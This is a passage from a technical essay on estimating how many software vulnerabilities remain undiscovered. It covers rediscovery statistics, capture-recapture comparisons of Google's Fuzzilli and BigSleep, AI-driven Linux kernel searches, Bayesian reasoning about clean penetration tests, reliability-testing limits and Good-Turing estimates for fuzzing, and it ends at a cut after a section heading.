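Herr and colleagues reject RAND's figure of about 6% a year as too low. Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of statistic. RAND's figure is a median, which hardly reflects the years in which many exploits became public. There must have been some such years, because the standard deviation of the yearly shares (6.79 points) was larger than the median. The effect is stronger over shorter intervals, and the median for 30 days was zero even though exploits kept becoming public.

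Another part of the RAND study gives a higher rate. Ablon and Bogart used a model with a constant risk of exposure and estimated that an exploit survives for 6.9 years on average. In that model, $1 - e^{-1/6.9}$, or about 13.5%, of exploits become public each year, which is close to what Herr and colleagues found. The model probably overstates the rate for a whole stockpile because it leaves out exploits whose flaws vanished when developers rewrote the code, so the true yearly rate for this collection is probably between 6% and 13.5%.

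Over short periods, the two studies really do differ. The constant-risk model implies that 3.5% of the private exploits become public within 90 days. In Chrome, a second party had reported 9.5% of the flaws within three months of the first report, and in Android 20.2%. More than 60% of these second reports came within a month. (The curves then flatten, but they would do so anyway, since a patch ends the count.)

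Second finds seem to cluster because searchers often look in the same place at the same time. Ozment suggested several causes: people use similar tools, the security-critical part of a product may be small, and when somebody discovers a new kind of flaw, others look for more examples of it. Searchers also converge on new targets. For example, between August and October 2004, people published 22 vulnerabilities in libraries that process image files. Researchers who spoke to Ablon and Bogart described the same habit, and one compared it to children's football, where everyone runs after the ball.

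The private group had good reason to search where others didn't, because an exploit loses much of its value once the flaw is public. Ablon and Bogart advise such groups to search the most complex parts of a program, which one researcher called "the most annoying", since fuzzers and bounty hunters are less likely to reach them. Rediscovery rates may also depend on severity. The bounty company Bugcrowd told Herr and colleagues that people rediscovered 16.9% of its most severe flaws, compared with 28.1% and 25.8% of those in the next two grades.

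None of these studies could count people who found a flaw and told nobody, so the true rates are higher, perhaps much higher. The low figures have still influenced practice. *SoK*, a survey of AI and vulnerability research (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), points out that finders commonly give a maintainer 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it, presuming that nobody else will find it in the meantime.

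Ablon and Bogart note that a low rediscovery rate could mean either that there are so many flaws that two searchers seldom find the same one, or that there are only a few and they are very hard to find. To tell which, one also needs to know how many flaws the second searcher found in total.

### Capture-recapture

Ecologists face the same problem when they estimate how many fish live in a lake. They catch some, mark them and put them back, and later catch some more. If a tenth of the second catch is marked, the first catch was probably about a tenth of all the fish.

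For software, let $N$ be the unknown number of vulnerabilities. One searcher finds $n_1$ of them, another finds $n_2$, and $m$ are common to both. If the second searcher is equally likely to find every flaw, whether or not the first found it, then the second searcher's share of the first searcher's finds should be about the same as the share of all flaws:

$$\frac{m}{n_1} \approx \frac{n_2}{N}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad N \approx \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}.$$

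Together, the two searchers have found $n_1 + n_2 - m$ different flaws. Subtracting this from the estimate gives the number that neither has found:

$$\frac{(n_1 - m)(n_2 - m)}{m}.$$

For the teams with 20 and 15 finds, an overlap of 12 gives a total of 25 vulnerabilities, with two left to find. An overlap of two gives a total of 150, with 117 left. Each team's count is the same in both cases, so the difference comes only from the overlap.

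Unlike fitting curves to reports, this method doesn't require a formula for how discovery slows down over time. But it only works if the software stays the same during both searches, somebody can reliably tell when two reports describe the same flaw, and the searchers work independently.

### A fuzzer and an AI system on the same code

Google runs two automated systems that search for flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript from web pages. Fuzzilli is a fuzzer designed for JavaScript engines, and BigSleep is an AI system that reads new code and writes test cases for the flaws it suspects. *Fuzzers vs. AI* (Groß, 2026), from Google's Project Zero, compares the two systems' reports from April to September 2026.

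Which searcher found more depends on what counts as a find. BigSleep filed 441 bug reports and Fuzzilli 316, but Fuzzilli had more reports labelled as vulnerabilities, 178 against 95. Many of these vulnerability reports were duplicates or needed no action. In one case, the reporting system filed a Fuzzilli bug and closed it later the same day, probably because a developer had just fixed the same flaw under another bug number. Groß therefore counted only vulnerabilities that had led to at least one fix and that nobody had marked as a duplicate or as intended behaviour. On that measure, BigSleep had 45 and Fuzzilli 37.

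Groß puts the overlap in the reported bugs at 25%. If that means shared finds as a percentage of all distinct flaws found, then $m/(37 + 45 - m)$ is 0.25, and $m$ is about 16. Groß also tested which vulnerabilities reported since 2023 each system could find, and the overlap was roughly 60%. Those tests concern a different set of flaws, so the 60% doesn't belong in the same formula as the 37 and the 45, but using it there shows how sensitive the result is to the overlap.

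| Overlap | Shared finds | Different flaws found | Estimated total | Estimated left to find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 16 | 66 | 104 | 38 |
| 60% | 31 | 51 | 54 | 3 |

The two systems together missed more than a third of the vulnerabilities under one figure and almost none under the other. Even if 16 is exactly right, chance alone gives the estimate of 104 a standard error of about 14. The definition of overlap matters even more, because if the 25% were a share of Fuzzilli's 37 finds, $m$ would be about 9 and the estimated total would be 185.

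Groß warns that the reports tend to understate the overlap. One likely reason is that developers fix flaws quickly. Fuzzilli usually starts testing new code within a few hours, while BigSleep runs once a day, so a flaw that one system reports may be fixed before the other can find it. This is like eating the first catch from the lake instead of putting it back. Excluding duplicates could also hide shared finds, because a bug tracker is supposed to mark the second report of a flaw as a duplicate. Both problems would make the estimate of 104 unreliable, and the quick fixes would make it too high.

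Both systems mainly search newly added code, so at best the estimate of 104 covers the vulnerabilities that developers had recently added to V8, not all the vulnerabilities in the engine.

Groß concludes more modestly that a substantial share of the flaws could be found by only one of the two systems, which holds at either overlap. With 16 shared finds, Fuzzilli found 36% of BigSleep's vulnerabilities and BigSleep found 43% of Fuzzilli's, so each missed more than half of what the other reported. Groß recommends that vendors use both.

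### Why easy flaws make the supply look small

The formula assumes that at least one of the searchers has the same chance of finding each flaw. In practice, some flaws are so easy to find that nearly everyone finds them. These increase the overlap between the searchers' findings, so the searchers appear to have found most of the program's flaws when they have found only the easy ones.

Suppose a program has 100 easy vulnerabilities and 900 hard ones, and any competent team has an 80% chance of finding each easy one and a 2% chance of finding each hard one. Two teams will each find about 98 vulnerabilities, 80 easy and 18 hard. They will have about 64 of the easy ones in common, but probably none of the hard ones. The formula gives an estimate of about 150 vulnerabilities, although the program has 1,000.

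In general, if each searcher has a chance $p_i$ of finding flaw $i$, each finds $\sum p_i$ flaws on average, and they share $\sum p_i^2$. The estimate is then close to

$$\frac{\left(\sum p_i\right)^2}{\sum p_i^2} = \frac{N}{1 + v^2},$$

where $v$ is the standard deviation of the chances divided by their mean. It equals $N$ only when all the chances are the same, and otherwise it is too low. In the example, $v^2$ is about 5.7, so the estimate is less than a sixth of the true number.

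Chrome's records suggest that real flaws vary this much, or nearly this much, in how easy they are to find. If all of Chrome's vulnerabilities had been equally easy to find, and the reports had arrived at random, only about 6% of the rediscovered ones should have had two or more duplicate reports. Herr and colleagues found that about 20% did, and one vulnerability in their data had 11 duplicates. The most natural explanation is that some flaws are easier to find than others, though part of the excess may arise because some flaws stay open longer and bounty hunters sometimes submit one flaw under several names.

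The $k/\lambda$ spread of hit rates that Brady and colleagues proposed makes the bias even worse. Suppose $k = 10$, testers hit the easiest flaws about once an hour, and two testers using the same method work separately for 1,000 hours each. On average, each finds 75 flaws, and 68 of these are the same. The estimated total is a little over 82, and they have already found 82 between them, so they would conclude that hardly any are left. Yet each tenfold increase in testing time would still turn up about 23 more.

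Using different methods introduces an error in the opposite direction. If a fuzzer is good at finding the flaws that an AI system tends to miss, and vice versa, they will share fewer finds than two independent searchers would, and the estimate will be too high. In the extreme case, each method can detect only the half of the flaws that the other can't, so $m$ is zero and the formula gives infinity. Fuzzilli and BigSleep probably have both problems to some degree, and the counts don't show which is larger. Flaws that neither searcher can detect don't affect $n_1$, $n_2$ or $m$, so even complete agreement between the searchers wouldn't reveal them.

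### What a new method finds in old code

Some of the clearest evidence of undetected flaws comes from people who searched well-tested software in a new way. A fuzzer needs a fuzz target, a small program that passes the fuzzer's inputs to one part of the software. Google (2024) had an AI model write new targets for projects that people were already fuzzing. One of these targets led to a vulnerability that had probably existed for two decades. Google judged that the existing human-written targets could not have reached it.

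In a second example, from the project cJSON, an AI-written target found a new vulnerability in a function that a human-written target already tested. This example is more troubling than the first for anyone who relies on coverage, the usual measure of how thorough fuzzing has been. A fuzzer can execute every line of a function without trying every combination of settings and data, and some flaws appear only in certain combinations.

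Searchers can also run the faulty code and not notice that anything went wrong. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) covers bugs that break unwritten rules for how software should behave. Such bugs rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect, so a fuzzer could run into one thousands of times and still give a clean result. Anthropic tried four ways of finding them with language models, and the simplest ones worked best. Specialised tools can also miss vulnerabilities. *Snapshotting our way to CVE-2026-9539* (Marchand, 2026) describes a fuzzer that the security company Quarkslab built for programs whose behaviour depends on earlier events, and explains why it failed to find CVE-2026-9539.

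Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) reports that the types of vulnerabilities are changing as well as the pace, which suggests that AI systems do more than find the same kinds of flaws sooner than people and fuzzers would. According to Kovacs (2026), in *Google*, a news report on that analysis, the flaws that AI finds are more likely to let an attacker run code remotely. This may partly reflect where people point the tools. Lbath and colleagues found in public records that people reported severe flaws that had survived for a decade or more in widely used code several times more often in 2026 than before. Many earlier searches of that code must have missed these flaws.

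Other groups combine the methods. Team Atlanta's *More CPUs Won't Find More Bugs* describes a system in which AI agents work alongside a fuzzer called Jazzer. One agent picks out a dangerous operation in the program, reads the code that leads to it and writes inputs meant to reach it. Another agent tries to turn the successful inputs into working exploits. The agents pass their inputs to the fuzzer, which varies them and passes useful inputs back. Sharing inputs is a sensible way to find more flaws, but it means the agents and the fuzzer no longer search independently, so the overlap between their findings can't be used to estimate how many flaws are left.

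### Three counts for the Linux kernel

Searchers can change their method without using a new kind of tool. In a keynote at the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, Yan Shoshitaishvili of Arizona State University described using AI models to search the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. The figures come from WeLiveSecurity's *Black Hat USA 2026* (2026), an account of the talk on a blog run by the security company ESET. The team's benchmark was a press report that Claude Mythos had found 479 vulnerabilities in the kernel.

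| Search | Vulnerabilities found, approximately |
|---|---|
| Earlier GPT models | 300 |
| Three GPT models, with a workflow similar to the one used with Mythos | 600 |
| The same, after training on the properties of known vulnerabilities | 1,000 |
| Claude Mythos, for comparison | 479 |

A workflow here is the series of steps that the surrounding software takes a model through. The team roughly doubled its count by changing the workflow, and overtook a newer model. Before the change, someone might have attributed the gap between 300 and 479 to the models. It would have been true that "GPT models found 300 vulnerabilities in Linux", but that number depended as much on the team's workflow as on the models or the kernel.

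These are round figures from a second-hand account, which doesn't make clear whether each total includes the finds from the previous stage or how many of the flaws the kernel's developers have confirmed. The team was finding flaws faster than it could report them, because a proper report requires detailed research and a proposed fix. It is also unclear how much computing time went into each stage. This matters because a longer search would have found more flaws even with the old workflow.

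The most useful number would be how many of the team's 1,000 vulnerabilities were among the 479 that Mythos found, but it is missing. If the team had found half of the Mythos flaws, the capture-recapture estimate for the kernel would be about 2,000. If it had found a tenth of them, the estimate would be about 10,000. Both estimates would probably be too low, because both searches are more likely to find the easy flaws, which increases the overlap. But they would at least show whether the two searches had nearly exhausted what such tools can find. Organisations that publish counts of AI-found vulnerabilities could make those counts much more informative by comparing their lists.

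### A clean result belongs to a method and a date

If the team had kept using its first workflow until it stopped finding anything new, it could have accurately reported a clean result for the kernel. That result would have applied only to that workflow, with those models, at that time. A few changes to the software around the models might still have turned up hundreds more vulnerabilities in the same kernel code. To judge whether a current tool would also find nothing, a later reader would need to know the model, the workflow, the amount of searching and the date.

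Test results can therefore go out of date even when the software doesn't change. For most of the period the rediscovery studies cover, methods improved gradually, so a test from the previous year was still a fair guide to what an attacker could find. In 2026, a result could be out of date within months, or even within a day, as with curl.

An owner can try to solve this by commissioning a second test with a different method and comparing the results, which works well if both tests find something. If both find nothing, $n_1$, $n_2$ and $m$ are all zero, and the formula gives zero divided by zero. Two clean results are more reassuring than one, but they don't show how many flaws the testers would have found if there had been any. That number has to come from other systems, where somebody did find flaws and can check which of them the same testers, using the same method, would have missed.

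## How much a test that finds nothing should change a probability

A test's detection probability, written $d$ here, is the chance that it finds a serious flaw if there is one. With an estimate of $d$ and of how likely a serious flaw was before the test, we can calculate how likely one is afterwards using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence.

Let $\pi$ be the probability of a serious flaw before the test. A clean result can come about in two ways. Either the flaw exists and the testers miss it, which has probability $\pi(1-d)$, or there is no flaw to find, which has probability $1-\pi$. The probability that a flaw exists after a clean result is the first as a share of both:

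$$P(\text{flaw} \mid \text{clean}) = \frac{\pi(1-d)}{\pi(1-d) + (1-\pi)}.$$

The arithmetic is easier in odds. A prior of 90% means odds of 9 to 1 that a flaw exists, and a clean result multiplies those odds by $1-d$. If $d$ is 50%, the odds fall to 4.5 to 1, a probability of 82%. If $d$ is 95%, they fall to 0.45 to 1, a probability of 31%.

| Probability of a flaw before the test | After a clean test, $d$ = 10% | $d$ = 50% | $d$ = 95% | $d$ = 99% |
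|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 89% | 82% | 31% | 8% |
| 50% | 47% | 33% | 5% | 1% |
| 10% | 9% | 5% | 0.6% | 0.1% |

A clean result affects the probability only through $1-d$, the chance that the test misses a flaw that exists, so a test that could not have found the flaw leaves the probability unchanged. A single test that finds nothing needs a detection probability of almost 99% to lower the probability of a flaw from 90% to 10%.

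The value of $d$ for a test depends on the flaw. In the random-search model, $d$ is $1 - e^{-\lambda t}$ for a test of $t$ hours and a flaw that testers hit $\lambda$ times an hour on average. Suppose the probability that a flaw exists is 90% before a 300-hour test that finds nothing. If testers would hit the flaw about once in 100 hours, the probability falls to 31%. If they would hit it once in 10,000 hours, it stays just under 90%.

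A second clean test by the same team can lower the probability of a flaw much less than an independent test would. Two independent clean tests, each with a 50% chance of detecting the flaw, would lower a 90% probability to 69%. But the 50% may be an average that reflects the client's uncertainty about the team's method. Suppose the method finds flaws of this kind either 95% or 5% of the time, and the client considers both equally likely. The first clean result still lowers the probability to 82%, but a second from the same team lowers it only to 80%. If the first test missed a flaw, the most likely reason is that the method doesn't suit it, and that reason applies to the second test too.

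The client therefore needs to know $d$, and hardly anyone measures it. Böhme (2018), in *Assurance in Software Testing*, recounts a meeting with a large company whose fuzzer helps certify the security of medical devices. The certification scheme did not specify how much fuzzing was enough, or what risk of an undiscovered vulnerability was acceptable. The individual researcher decided when to stop, mostly from experience. This was one company's practice some years ago, but a typical penetration test report has the same gap. A reader who thinks $d$ could be anything from 50% to 95% can't say whether a flaw is probably there.

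### The rule of three

When a test consists of many similar trials, there is a way to limit the failure rate without estimating $d$. It requires favourable assumptions. The trials must be independent, they must be a random sample of real use, and each must fail with the same unknown probability $p$. The chance that all $n$ trials succeed is then $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving for $p$ gives

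$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} = \frac{2.996}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three: after $n$ trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about $3/n$.

Suppose a system passes 3,000 trials without a failure, which puts the upper bound on its failure rate at one in 1,000 uses. At that rate, a million uses would produce about 1,000 failures. To lower the bound to about one failure in a million uses, testers would need three million clean trials, three times the number of uses.

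*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains that the "95%" means that if the failure rate were above the bound, a clean run this long would happen at most 5% of the time. It doesn't mean there is a 95% probability that the rate is below the bound. Calculating that probability requires a prior, as it did for a single flaw.

One common choice is the uniform prior, which treats every failure probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely. It happens to give nearly the same bound, because it requires just one trial fewer. It also gives a direct forecast. After $n$ clean trials, the chance that the next $m$ uses are all free of failure is

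$$\frac{n+1}{n+m+1}.$$

For 3,000 trials and a million uses, this is 0.3%, and the expected number of failures is about 333. This forecast is lower than the 1,000 failures implied by the bound because it averages over all the failure rates that could have produced 3,000 trials without a failure, and many of those rates are well below the bound.

All of this concerns failures in ordinary use. An attacker looks for inputs that cause failures, so even a correct bound on the failure rate for ordinary users may offer little protection. Human testers don't choose inputs at random either.

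### Why testing can't show very low failure rates

Some systems must fail far less often than once in 1,000 uses. For civil airliners, the usual requirement is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of flight. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) asked what a long run without failures could show about software that has to be this reliable.

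They assume that the program fails at a constant but unknown rate $\lambda$, so that it survives $t$ hours with probability $e^{-\lambda t}$. To represent an observer who knows nothing about the program, they treat every value of $\lambda$ as equally likely. After $t_0$ hours without a failure, Bayes' rule multiplies this flat prior by $e^{-\lambda t_0}$, and scaling the result so that the probabilities add up to one gives a density of $t_0 e^{-\lambda t_0}$. The chance of surviving another $t$ hours is the average of $e^{-\lambda t}$ over that density:

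$$\int_0^\infty e^{-\lambda t}\, t_0 e^{-\lambda t_0}\, d\lambda = \frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}.$$

When $t = t_0$, this is one half, so under a prior of ignorance, a program that has run for some period without failing has even odds of surviving another period of the same length. A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has a 50% chance of lasting another 1,000, a 9% chance of lasting another 10,000, and a 0.1% chance of lasting another million. It would have to run for a billion hours without failing, or about 114,000 years, to have even odds of lasting another billion.

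Littlewood and Strigini call the flat prior rather unrealistic. A common alternative gives low failure rates more weight, in proportion to $1/\sqrt{\lambda}$. This raises the chance of surviving another period as long as the test from 50% to 71%. But a 50% chance of lasting a billion hours would still take 333 million hours of testing without a failure. Littlewood and Strigini argue that such changes in how to represent ignorance can't close a gap of several orders of magnitude.

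Someone with prior knowledge of a program can draw a stronger conclusion from a clean test, but most of their confidence must come from that prior knowledge. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, an observer wants to conclude, after 1,000 hours without a failure, that the program has a 50% chance of running for a million hours without one. The observer must have put that chance at 45.8% before the test, so the test raised it by only 4.2 percentage points.

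A good development method offers only limited support for such a strong prior. If we start out knowing nothing about a method, and all $n$ products built with it have been sufficiently reliable, the probability that the next one will be too is $(n+1)/(n+2)$. Ten successes out of ten give a respectable 92%, but few methods have produced ten products confirmed to be extremely reliable, and the new product may differ from the old ones in some way that matters.

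Butler and Finelli reached the same conclusion at NASA in the same year, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They consider a system with a one-in-a-billion probability of failing during a ten-hour mission, which gives a mean time to failure of ten billion hours. Testing one copy until it fails would take over 1.1 million years on average, and testing 10,000 copies at once would take 114 years. The testers would need to wait for three failures rather than one to limit the chance of rejecting a good system to 5% and the chance of accepting one ten times worse to about 1%. That would take 342 years with 10,000 copies.

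Even when flaws are fixed along the way, testing isn't a practical way to show very high reliability. In one program that Butler and Finelli examined, removing six bugs had cut the failure probability from 98% to 0.08% per input. Extending the trend, they calculated that the program would need 23 repairs to meet the requirement, and that finding the 23rd bug alone would take 340,000 years. In test data that Littlewood and Strigini give for a command and control system, the mean time to failure grew only about 3.6 times while the total testing time grew almost twelvefold.

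Another proposal was to have separate teams write several versions of a program and have the versions vote on the output. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and the versions fail independently, two of them will almost never fail together. But testers also need evidence that the failures are independent. If two versions fail together once in ten million hours, about a thousand times as often as independence would imply, a century of testing would most likely show no joint failure, and the testers would conclude that the versions were independent. Researchers had 27 versions of one program written, ran each on a million inputs, and found that joint failures were far more common than independence predicts. Two penetration testing teams that both find nothing may likewise have missed the same flaw for the same reason.

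These arguments apply to extreme requirements, but not to every system. Butler and Finelli point out that 16 days of testing would be enough for a system that handles only one input a month, if testers can run each input in a tenth of a second. Much modern software can be sped up like this for testing. But Littlewood and Strigini (2011), reviewing the debate after 20 years in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, observe that faster testing makes other doubts more important, such as whether the test equipment generates the right inputs and whether the program that checks the outputs recognises a failure. They also deny having set any fixed numerical limit on what testing can show. The limit depends on the system, the claim and how much testing somebody will pay for. Supporting a claim of at most one failure in 10,000 uses with 95% confidence takes about 30,000 trials without a failure,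 which is often feasible.

### Choosing the worst prior

When the data contain no failures, the conclusion depends heavily on the prior, and few people can justify a complete one. An engineer might defend the statement "I am 90% confident that the failure rate is below one in 10,000" from experience with similar products, but would struggle to defend a probability for every possible failure rate. Conservative Bayesian inference, which Bishop, Bloomfield and three colleagues introduced in 2011, requires only the first statement. It uses whichever prior consistent with that statement gives the least favourable answer.

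Suppose the assessor's confidence is $\theta$ that the failure probability is at most $\epsilon$, a target that the developers tried to reach. The assessor wants to claim that it is at most $p$, a less demanding bound, after $n$ clean trials. To find the worst prior, place the probability where it does the claim most harm. The share $\theta$ has to lie between 0 and $\epsilon$, and it helps the claim least at $\epsilon$ itself, because a system with that failure rate is the least likely of these to pass every trial. The remaining $1-\theta$ does most harm just above $p$, where the claim is false but a clean run is still as likely as it can be. Zhao and colleagues prove that this is the worst case, and the confidence in the claim is then

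$$\frac{\theta(1-\epsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\epsilon)^n + (1-\theta)(1-p)^n}.$$

This is Bayes' rule applied to two possible systems, one that exactly meets the target and one that narrowly fails to meet the claim. If the claim is one failure in 1,000 trials and the target is one in 10,000, an assessor who starts with 10% confidence in the target ends with 62% confidence in the claim after the 3,000 clean trials of the earlier example. Starting from 50% gives 94%, and 90% gives 99%.

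Zhao and colleagues apply the formula to self-driving cars. To claim with 95% confidence that a car causes fatal accidents no more often than human drivers do (about once in 92 million miles), the classical method requires 275 million miles without a fatal accident. An assessor who is already 90% confident that the car is a hundred times safer than human drivers needs only 69 million, while one who is 10% confident needs 476 million. The method can therefore require a shorter test than the rule of three, but the assessor must state the belief that shortens it. The method also never supports a claim stronger than the target. An assessor with no evidence about failure rates below $\epsilon$ can't gain any confidence in them from this formula, however long the clean run.

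*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) shows how much the details of a complete prior can affect a conclusion. Under the uniform prior, 4,602 clean trials justify about 99% confidence that the next 46 uses will succeed. Salako and Muhammad then kept only the probabilities that the uniform prior gives to three broad ranges of failure rate, and used the worst prior that agreed with them. The same claim then needed between 39,000 and 47,000 clean trials, depending on where they drew the ranges. Details of the uniform prior that nobody had offered evidence for had replaced about nine-tenths of those trials.

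Which prior is worst depends on the question. The prior that minimises confidence in a bound on the failure rate isn't the one that minimises the chance of a million uses without failure, and Zhao and colleagues show that an assessor who reuses the worst prior for one question to answer another will be too optimistic. Salako and Muhammad (2026) find in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* that a vehicle log that records failures, but not whether the software missed a hazard or raised a false alarm, can also lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when the assessor tries to use it conservatively.

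In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022), a long run of trials without a failure first raises and eventually lowers the confidence of an assessor who doubts that the trials are independent. A simplified version with three possibilities shows why. The assessor is judging the claim that a system fails at most once in 10,000 uses. They give 75% probability to the system failing once in 100,000 trials, and 24% to it failing slightly more than once in 10,000. The last 1% goes to the possibility that the system is just as bad as in the second case but the trials can't reveal it, perhaps because they are all too easy or because the checking program misses failures.

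| Clean trials | Confidence in the claim |
|---|---|
| 0 | 75% |
| 50,000 | 97.5% |
| 100,000 | 96.5% |
| 500,000 | 34% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.3% |

The first 50,000 trials nearly rule out the possibility that the system is bad and the testing is sound. But even the good system should have failed about ten times in a million trials, so a perfect record that long suggests the trials are faulty. The collapse in confidence depends on the worst prior, which puts the whole 75% on a system that is good but imperfect. Salako and Zhao show that it disappears if the assessor has some confidence that the system has no faults, since a faultless system would also pass every trial. With 70% on a faultless system and 10% on trials whose results tend to repeat, confidence levels off at about 87.5%. More of the same testing can't raise it further, so the assessor has to check the trials themselves.

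### The chance that the next input shows something new

The rule of three uses only the number of trials. A fuzzer also records which parts of the program each input exercised, and these records contain evidence about what the fuzzer hasn't reached yet. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, analyzes them with a method from ecology. An ecologist collecting insects in a rain forest wants to know how likely the next insect is to belong to a species not yet in the collection. Here, each input corresponds to an insect, and the path it takes through the program corresponds to its species.

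The estimate comes from a formula known as Good–Turing. If $n$ is the number of inputs so far and $f_1$ is the number of species that have appeared exactly once, the chance that the next input shows a new species is about

$$\hat U = \frac{f_1}{n}.$$

Suppose a fuzzer runs 1,000 inputs, of which 600 take path A, 300 take B, 90 take C, five take D and two take E, while F, G and H are taken once each. Three paths have appeared exactly once, so the estimated chance that the next input takes a new path is 3/1,000, or 0.3%. This works because any of the 1,000 inputs could have come last, and it would have shown a new path only if no other input took that path, which is true of three of them.

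If path $i$ has probability $p_i$, then after $n$ inputs the expected chance that the next one takes a new path is $\sum p_i(1-p_i)^n$. This is almost the same sum that Brady and colleagues used for the failure rate of a program under repair. Good–Turing estimates this chance from the counts, without any assumption about how the probabilities are distributed.

Böhme applies this to vulnerabilities by treating an input that crashes the program as a species of its own. If no crash has occurred, every crash belongs to a species not yet seen, so the chance that the next input causes a crash can't exceed the chance that it reveals a new species. $\hat U$ therefore estimates an upper limit on what Böhme calls the residual risk. Böhme ran the fuzzer AFL for a week on libjpeg-turbo, a widely used library for reading images, and the library never crashed.

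| | After 12 hours | After 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs so far | 63.6 million | 124.8 million |
| Paths seen exactly once | 447 | 95 |
| Paths seen exactly twice | 70 | 42 |
| Estimated chance that the next input takes a new path | 7 in a million | 0.8 in a million |
| Estimated share of reachable paths already found | 78% | 98% |

The 0.8 in a million is the chance that the next input reaches a new path, not the chance that the library has a vulnerability. At about 1,400 inputs a second, AFL would still reach a new path every 15 minutes on average, and any of those paths might have contained a flaw. For the crash rate alone, the rule of three gives a tighter limit, about 0.02 in a million per input after 24 hours. Good–Turing is more useful for deciding whether to continue, because it estimates how often the fuzzer is still reaching new behaviour.

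Both limits cover only the inputs this fuzzer can generate from its starting files and the flaws its checking software can detect.

The estimated share of paths found comes from a related formula, Chao1, which puts the number of unseen species at about $f_1^2/(2f_2)$, where $f_1$ and $f_2$ are the numbers of species seen exactly once and exactly twice. For libjpeg-turbo, it gives an estimated total of roughly 6,370 paths after 12 hours and 5,200 after 24. By the end of the week, AFL had found 5,392 paths, more than the 24-hour estimate of the total, so the estimate that it had found 98% of paths by then was slightly too high.

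AFL also breaks the assumption that every input comes from the same distribution, because it keeps any input that takes a new path and generates many variations of it. This can make $\hat U$ too low in two ways. The variations often take the same path, so a rare path stops counting as one seen only once, although the program has as many undiscovered paths as before. A newly found path can also make a flaw reachable for the first time. If that happens after 90 million of 100 million inputs, only the last ten million could have found the flaw or anything near it, but the formula divides by all 100 million, so it understates the current chance of a discovery there by a factor of ten.

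Böhme tested the estimates on six programs over more than eight months of fuzzing. He found that the estimates had reasonably low bias, which shrank as AFL generated more inputs, but they missed at least one sudden change. Ten minutes into the libjpeg-turbo run, AFL had executed 70.5% of the program's statements, and the forecast for five minutes later was 71.7%. The actual figure was 83.3%, a jump that Böhme attributes to the way AFL adapts. An engineer who stops just before such a jump, like the one in Böhme and Falk's XML library, may underestimate the residual risk.

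## Where a penetration test departs from random sampling

The rule of three and related formulas assume that testers draw their trials at random from real use. Penetration testers instead choose the attacks they expect to work, within a scope and deadline set by the contract, and they often share tools and habits with other testers. Later attackers don't act at random either, because they can study the system, including its latest repairs, before they decide what to try.

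### Ordinary inputs and chosen inputs

Tolven is an open-source web application for medical records that lets doctors keep lists of a patient's allergies and medications. *Improving the Security of Electronic Health Record Systems* (Austin, 2011) reports that two students who examined Tolven for a university course found a string of text that worked as an attack in five of the fields for creating these lists. The text contained a script that Tolven didn't filter out, so a browser could run it, a type of flaw called cross-site scripting.

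Suppose hospital staff make three million ordinary entries in these fields and nothing goes wrong. By the rule of three, at most about one ordinary entry in a million causes a failure. That is probably true, since staff don't enter scripts in the allergy field, but an attacker who enters one there succeeds every time.

To put this generally, let $D(x)$ be the share of ordinary inputs that consist of $x$, and let $F(x)$ be 1 if $x$ breaks a security rule and 0 if it doesn't. An attacker uses the same inputs with different frequencies, $A(x)$. The failure rate in ordinary use, $p$, and the attacker's success rate per attempt, $q$, are then

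$$p = \sum_x D(x)F(x), \qquad q = \sum_x A(x)F(x).$$

If the attacker uses no input more than $r$ times as often as ordinary users do, $q$ is at most $rp$. With $p$ at one in a million and $r$ at 1,000, at most one attempt in 1,000 succeeds on average. But attackers look for inputs that ordinary users never enter. For those inputs $r$ has no upper limit, so a low $p$ doesn't limit $q$.

Testers can get closer to the right quantity by sampling attacks instead of ordinary inputs. Suppose they draw 300 attack strings at random from a large collection, and the system blocks them all. The success rate for such strings is then at most about 1%. At that rate, an attacker who draws another 300 strings from the same collection has a 95% chance of at least one success, and can then use the successful string again and again. The 95% is about the same for any large number of strings, as long as the attacker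 tries as many as the testers did. (The forecast from a uniform prior is less gloomy, at about 50%.)

Real attackers also learn from their failures. A four-digit code has 10,000 possibilities, so testers who try 300 at random have a 97% chance of missing the right one. If the lock reveals whether each digit is right, an attacker who notices this can find the code one digit at a time in at most 40 tries. The testers' estimate of the failure rate for random codes would still be correct.

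### What the contract leaves out

A test can't find flaws in parts of the system that the contract excludes. If those parts contain 30% of the possible serious flaws, weighted by likelihood, the test's overall detection probability can't exceed 70%, however long it lasts. A clean result would then lower a 90% probability of a serious flaw to 73% at best. Limits on what testers know have a similar effect. The guidance *S 5.150 Performing penetration tests* warns that a black-box test, in which the testers start without inside information, may overlook attacks by well-informed insiders. It recommends giving testers all the information they need.

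The contract also fixes the team's size and the end date, limits that don't apply to an attacker. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023) points out that a testing team has a limited range of expertise, while a public product may face many attackers who know different techniques.

Testers who can choose how long to continue may decide based on what they have found so far. Austin's group spent about 15 hours on Tolven, where it found nothing, and 30 on a second medical records system, OpenEMR, because the vulnerabilities it found there suggested that there were more. If this is common, tests that find nothing will tend to be shorter.

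### A clean test of a flawed system

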